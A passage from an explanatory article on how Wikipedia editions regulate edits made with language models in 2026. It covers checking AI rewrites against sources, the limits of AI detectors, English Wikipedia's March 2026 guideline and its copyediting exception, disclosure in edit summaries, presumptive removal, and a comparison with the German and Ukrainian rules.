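| About 40 people signed | 40 residents petitioned | Opens source 3 to check the number and where the people lived |
| None | The petition demonstrates the bridge's importance | Removes it unless source 3 draws that conclusion |

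Starting with the old paragraph helps because reviewers can't tell from the new one alone that a claim was removed. Someone who reads only the new version might question "elegant" but wouldn't know that the old one mentioned a miller.

The old wording can also be wrong, so the reviewer opens the source before deciding which wording to keep. If the diary never mentions carts, both versions fail verification, and undoing the edit only restores an older mistake.

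A full check of this short paragraph could require opening three sources. A patroller with less time can scan the removed text for words such as "probably", "about" and "according to", then look at how the new sentences end. This scan will miss some changes, including the one from "often" to "main". The patroller can also undo the whole edit and ask the editor to put back the useful parts. The June 2026 text of Wikipedia's information page on large language models supports leaving this work to the editor when the text is known to come from a model, because whoever adds or restores such text is responsible for showing that it complies with policy.

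A reviewer could also ask a model to list the differences between the two paragraphs. The list would help show where to look, but it wouldn't be a reason to approve the edit, since Gemma passed nearly a quarter of the altered rewrites even with the checklist. Gemma was also the most lenient judge of the bare edits, which it hadn't written, so having written the rewrites itself may not explain why it passed so many of them.

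### What AI detectors add

Reviewers can use an AI detector to find edits that deserve a full check, as Wiki Education did with Pangram. This is especially useful when nothing in the edit summary suggests AI use.

Detectors are much less useful for lightly edited text. If a chatbot changes six words in a 300-word paragraph, people still wrote 98% of it, so a detector is right to classify it as human-written. If the chatbot only deleted "probably", a detector that examines newly added text has nothing to classify. Consistent with this, Pangram does not flag Grammarly's smallest corrections.

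A detector can therefore miss a light edit that changed a claim and flag a heavy rewrite that changed none. A more sensitive setting might catch more of the light edits, but it would also flag more people who used no AI. Some editors write much like language models, according to English Wikipedia's guideline as Boing Boing quoted it in March 2026. The guideline requires more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify sanctions, and recommends considering whether the text complies with the content policies and looking at the editor's other recent edits.

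Wikipedia has also started to look for technical traces instead of style. Since 24 September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has warned people when they paste text that carries metadata from a major chatbot, and the other language editions followed on 8 October. The warning could work even when only one word in a paragraph has changed, and it lets people reconsider before publishing. But it can't detect a correction typed by hand, or pasted text that has lost its metadata.

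### English Wikipedia's rule of March 2026

English Wikipedia's previous guideline on language models was a few months old when editors replaced it. Willison (2025) quotes the version adopted on 24 November 2025, under which language models should not generate new articles "from scratch". That rule didn't prohibit using a chatbot to rewrite an existing article.

*Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news round-up in The Signpost, traces the discussion of a replacement back to December 2025. It aimed to limit large-scale disruptive use, spare volunteers clean-up work, stop new users from adding invented sources, and protect people from unfair accusations. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that earlier attempts had failed. Lebleu said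 contributors agreed that something should change but found the proposals too vague or too rigid.

Lebleu then proposed a text by another editor, Kowal2701, in a request for comment, a public discussion in which editors seek consensus. The text passed almost unanimously, and the guideline changed on 20 March 2026. The Australian Computer Society's report *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the result as 40 to 2.

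Clean-up work was a major reason for the support. The Signpost reports that this work, including detecting undeclared AI use, was a key frustration in the discussion. Lebleu also told Adair that AI agents, which can edit without a person making each change, can run "24 hours per day" and so cause more disruption than a person could even with a chatbot's help. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages in early March.

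#### From "refinements" to "basic copyedits"

Wikipedia's new guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibited using them to generate or rewrite article content, except for translation and for help with an editor's own writing. Under the 22 March text, editors could use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing, provided they reviewed the suggestions and the model did not introduce content of its own.

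By 27 March, the guideline's wording had changed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits". The published accounts of the rule give no reason for the change, but someone could have described a complete rewording as a refinement, even though the same guideline prohibited rewriting. "Basic copyedits" leaves less room for that reading.

The change still left people to decide what "basic" meant. By 1 April, Wikipedia's information page on large language models explained that basic copyediting stops short of fundamental rephrasing, and that "intermediate" and "advanced" copyediting count as rewriting. As an information page rather than a guideline, it has less authority than the rule it explains.

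The guideline's examples of language models also included Grammarly by 21 April, when Bluerasberry and colleagues quoted it. This matters for people who think of Grammarly as a spelling checker rather than AI.

The exception is also unclear about text that other people wrote, because it mentions only editors' "own writing". Many of the edits that volunteers complain about start from someone else's paragraph. A strict reader could conclude that nobody may use a chatbot even to correct an apostrophe in another editor's text, while a more lenient one could answer that the ban covers only generating and rewriting. Under both readings, editors may not use a chatbot to reword someone else's paragraph for readability.

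The information page allows uses in which the model writes none of the article. An editor can ask a chatbot to criticise a paragraph, or to find repeated information or a contradiction between the text and the summary box beside it. The editor then decides whether the advice is sound and makes any change by hand.

### Disclosure in edit summaries

English Wikipedia advises editors to name any language model they use in the edit summary, but doesn't require it. A proposed large language model policy, which didn't gain consensus, would have required editors to check a model's output by hand and disclose that they used it, including which model. Other editors could have removed text without further discussion if its author hadn't disclosed using a model.

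Reviewers need to know what an edit changed as well as which model was used. The summary "Improved with ChatGPT" signals that the edit may need checking but doesn't describe the changes. A better summary would be "Spelling and punctuation only, suggested by ChatGPT, each change checked in the diff". A patroller can compare that with the diff in seconds and see that it is wrong if whole sentences have changed.

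Since March 2026, disclosing AI use has also been risky for some editors. An editor who writes "rewritten with ChatGPT" admits to an edit that the guideline prohibits, and might have escaped notice by writing "copy edit" instead. Editors who use AI only for basic copyediting risk less by disclosing it, so voluntary disclosure will tend to miss the heavy rewrites that most need checking.

### Presumptive removal

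Volunteers sometimes discover that one person has made hundreds of AI rewrites. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and undoing an edit takes one, a volunteer would need 50 hours to check 200 rewrites but less than four hours to undo them all.

The June 2026 text of Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers assume that a series of edits violates policy and undo it without reviewing each edit. If the editor who made them is the only significant contributor to an article, volunteers may propose the whole article for deletion, and an administrator can delete it if nobody objects within five days.

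The guideline sets conditions for this. At least one of the following must be true of the person who added the text:

- Administrators have blocked the person, at least partly, for AI use.
- The person has made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.
- The person has disclosed AI use and agreed to the clean-up.
- Editors at a noticeboard have reached consensus that presumptive removal is appropriate.

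If a block is still active, the person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and there must be no appeal or discussion under way. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. This protects an inactive editor's older work, because volunteers have to establish when the person started using AI, and edits from before ChatGPT's release are very unlikely to qualify.

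Volunteers who remove text should use the edit summary to link to the guideline and the discussion that justifies the removal, and to invite others to restore the text. Anyone may restore it, but they must first review all of the text and its sources and correct any problems. They then become responsible for it.

Presumptive removal also undoes good edits. If 50 of the 200 rewrites in the example did harm, removing them all would undo 150 harmless ones, and some of the useful ones might never return. This loss seems acceptable for polished wording, because the earlier text usually still makes the same points. The loss is greater if the person also added well-sourced facts, or if other editors have since built on the rewritten text.

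The information page likewise lets reviewers act on an individual edit without identifying a particular false or unsourced statement, if the text's AI origin is at least reasonably certain. It acknowledges that the origin is very often uncertain. When an otherwise reliable editor makes a suspicious edit, comparing the claims is safer than guessing who wrote them.

Editors have also widened the rule for deleting pages without a long discussion. The Signpost reported in August 2026 that the rule now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs of them. The rule doesn't help much with a bad refinement, because deleting the page would also remove the article that people had written.

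### German and Ukrainian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. German Wikipedia acted a month before the English edition and was more divided. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports a vote of 208 to 108, or 65.8% in favour. Several opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority, which the vote narrowly missed.

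InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) describes the guideline that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted in May. The guideline is similar to English Wikipedia's and also allows AI help with tasks such as finding reliable sources.

| Edition | Decision | Corrections with AI | Translation with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Vote ended 15 February 2026 | Spelling and grammar | Allowed if the editor fully checks its accuracy |
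| English | Guideline changed 20 March 2026 | Basic copyedits to the editor's own writing | Allowed under a separate guideline |
| Ukrainian | Guideline adopted May 2026 | Proofreading the editor's own text | Allowed if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully |

The German exception allows fewer kinds of changes than the English one. An editor on the English wiki may accept a chatbot's suggestion to cut a redundant phrase, while the German rule prohibits copying suggested wording unless the change corrects spelling or grammar. But as The Decoder describes it, the German exception isn't limited to the editor's own text.

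German Wikipedia also bans tools that make edits without a person reviewing each change. Repeat offenders can receive permanent blocks, but only when the evidence is very clear. None of the three editions lets a chatbot rewrite an article to make it more readable.

### Arguments over limited use

David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that English Wikipedia's rule was not strict enough and that less AI-generated content was always better. Barkeep49, another experienced editor, also wants humans to write Wikipedia, but praised the rule for recognising that language models have some use.

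A complete ban would be simpler to state, since nobody would have to decide whether a change was basic. But it would be harder to enforce, because a chatbot's apostrophe correction looks the same as a person's. Banning that correction would do little for readers if the editor really changed only the apostrophe.

The German critics also made a broader objection, that the ban can't be enforced. One wrote, "Well-intentioned, but without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable". This is a good argument against relying on the rule alone, since many light edits will go unnoticed. But honest editors may follow the rule even if nobody could catch them breaking it, and reviewers can use it against obvious rewrites without arguing over every sentence.

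The argument for helping non-native writers is harder to answer. A historian in Lviv might know sources that no active English-speaking editor has read, and write accurate but awkward English. Basic copyediting could fix the spelling and perhaps a missing "the", but the historian may need whole sentences rephrased. If the rule discourages such people, English Wikipedia loses their knowledge.

The information page mentions non-native speakers only in its advice on discussion comments. They may use a language model to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words, with a warning that the model may change the meaning. Under the page's advice, a dedicated grammar checker is preferable, but the distinction is not simple because the guideline now lists Grammarly as a language model.

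One reply is that another editor can polish an awkward sentence later, while a fluent sentence that makes the wrong claim may stay for years. A non-native writer may also find it harder to notice that "was associated with" has become "led to". But the historian knows what is in the sources and what the sentence was supposed to mean, which is an advantage over a fluent editor who asks a chatbot to refine a stranger's paragraph without opening the sources.

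The translation exception makes the rule look uneven. The historian could write the article for Ukrainian Wikipedia and have a language model translate every sentence into English, subject to the translation guideline, but couldn't have the same model rephrase an awkward English draft. The historian could check the rephrased version against the draft claim by claim, just as a translator can check a translation against the original, so having a complete original to check against doesn't seem to justify treating the two cases differently.

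Under the present rule, the historian can post the awkward paragraph and its sources on the article's discussion page and ask a fluent editor to help with the wording. This takes longer than using a chatbot and depends on somebody answering, but the editor can ask whether "probably" is there for a reason.
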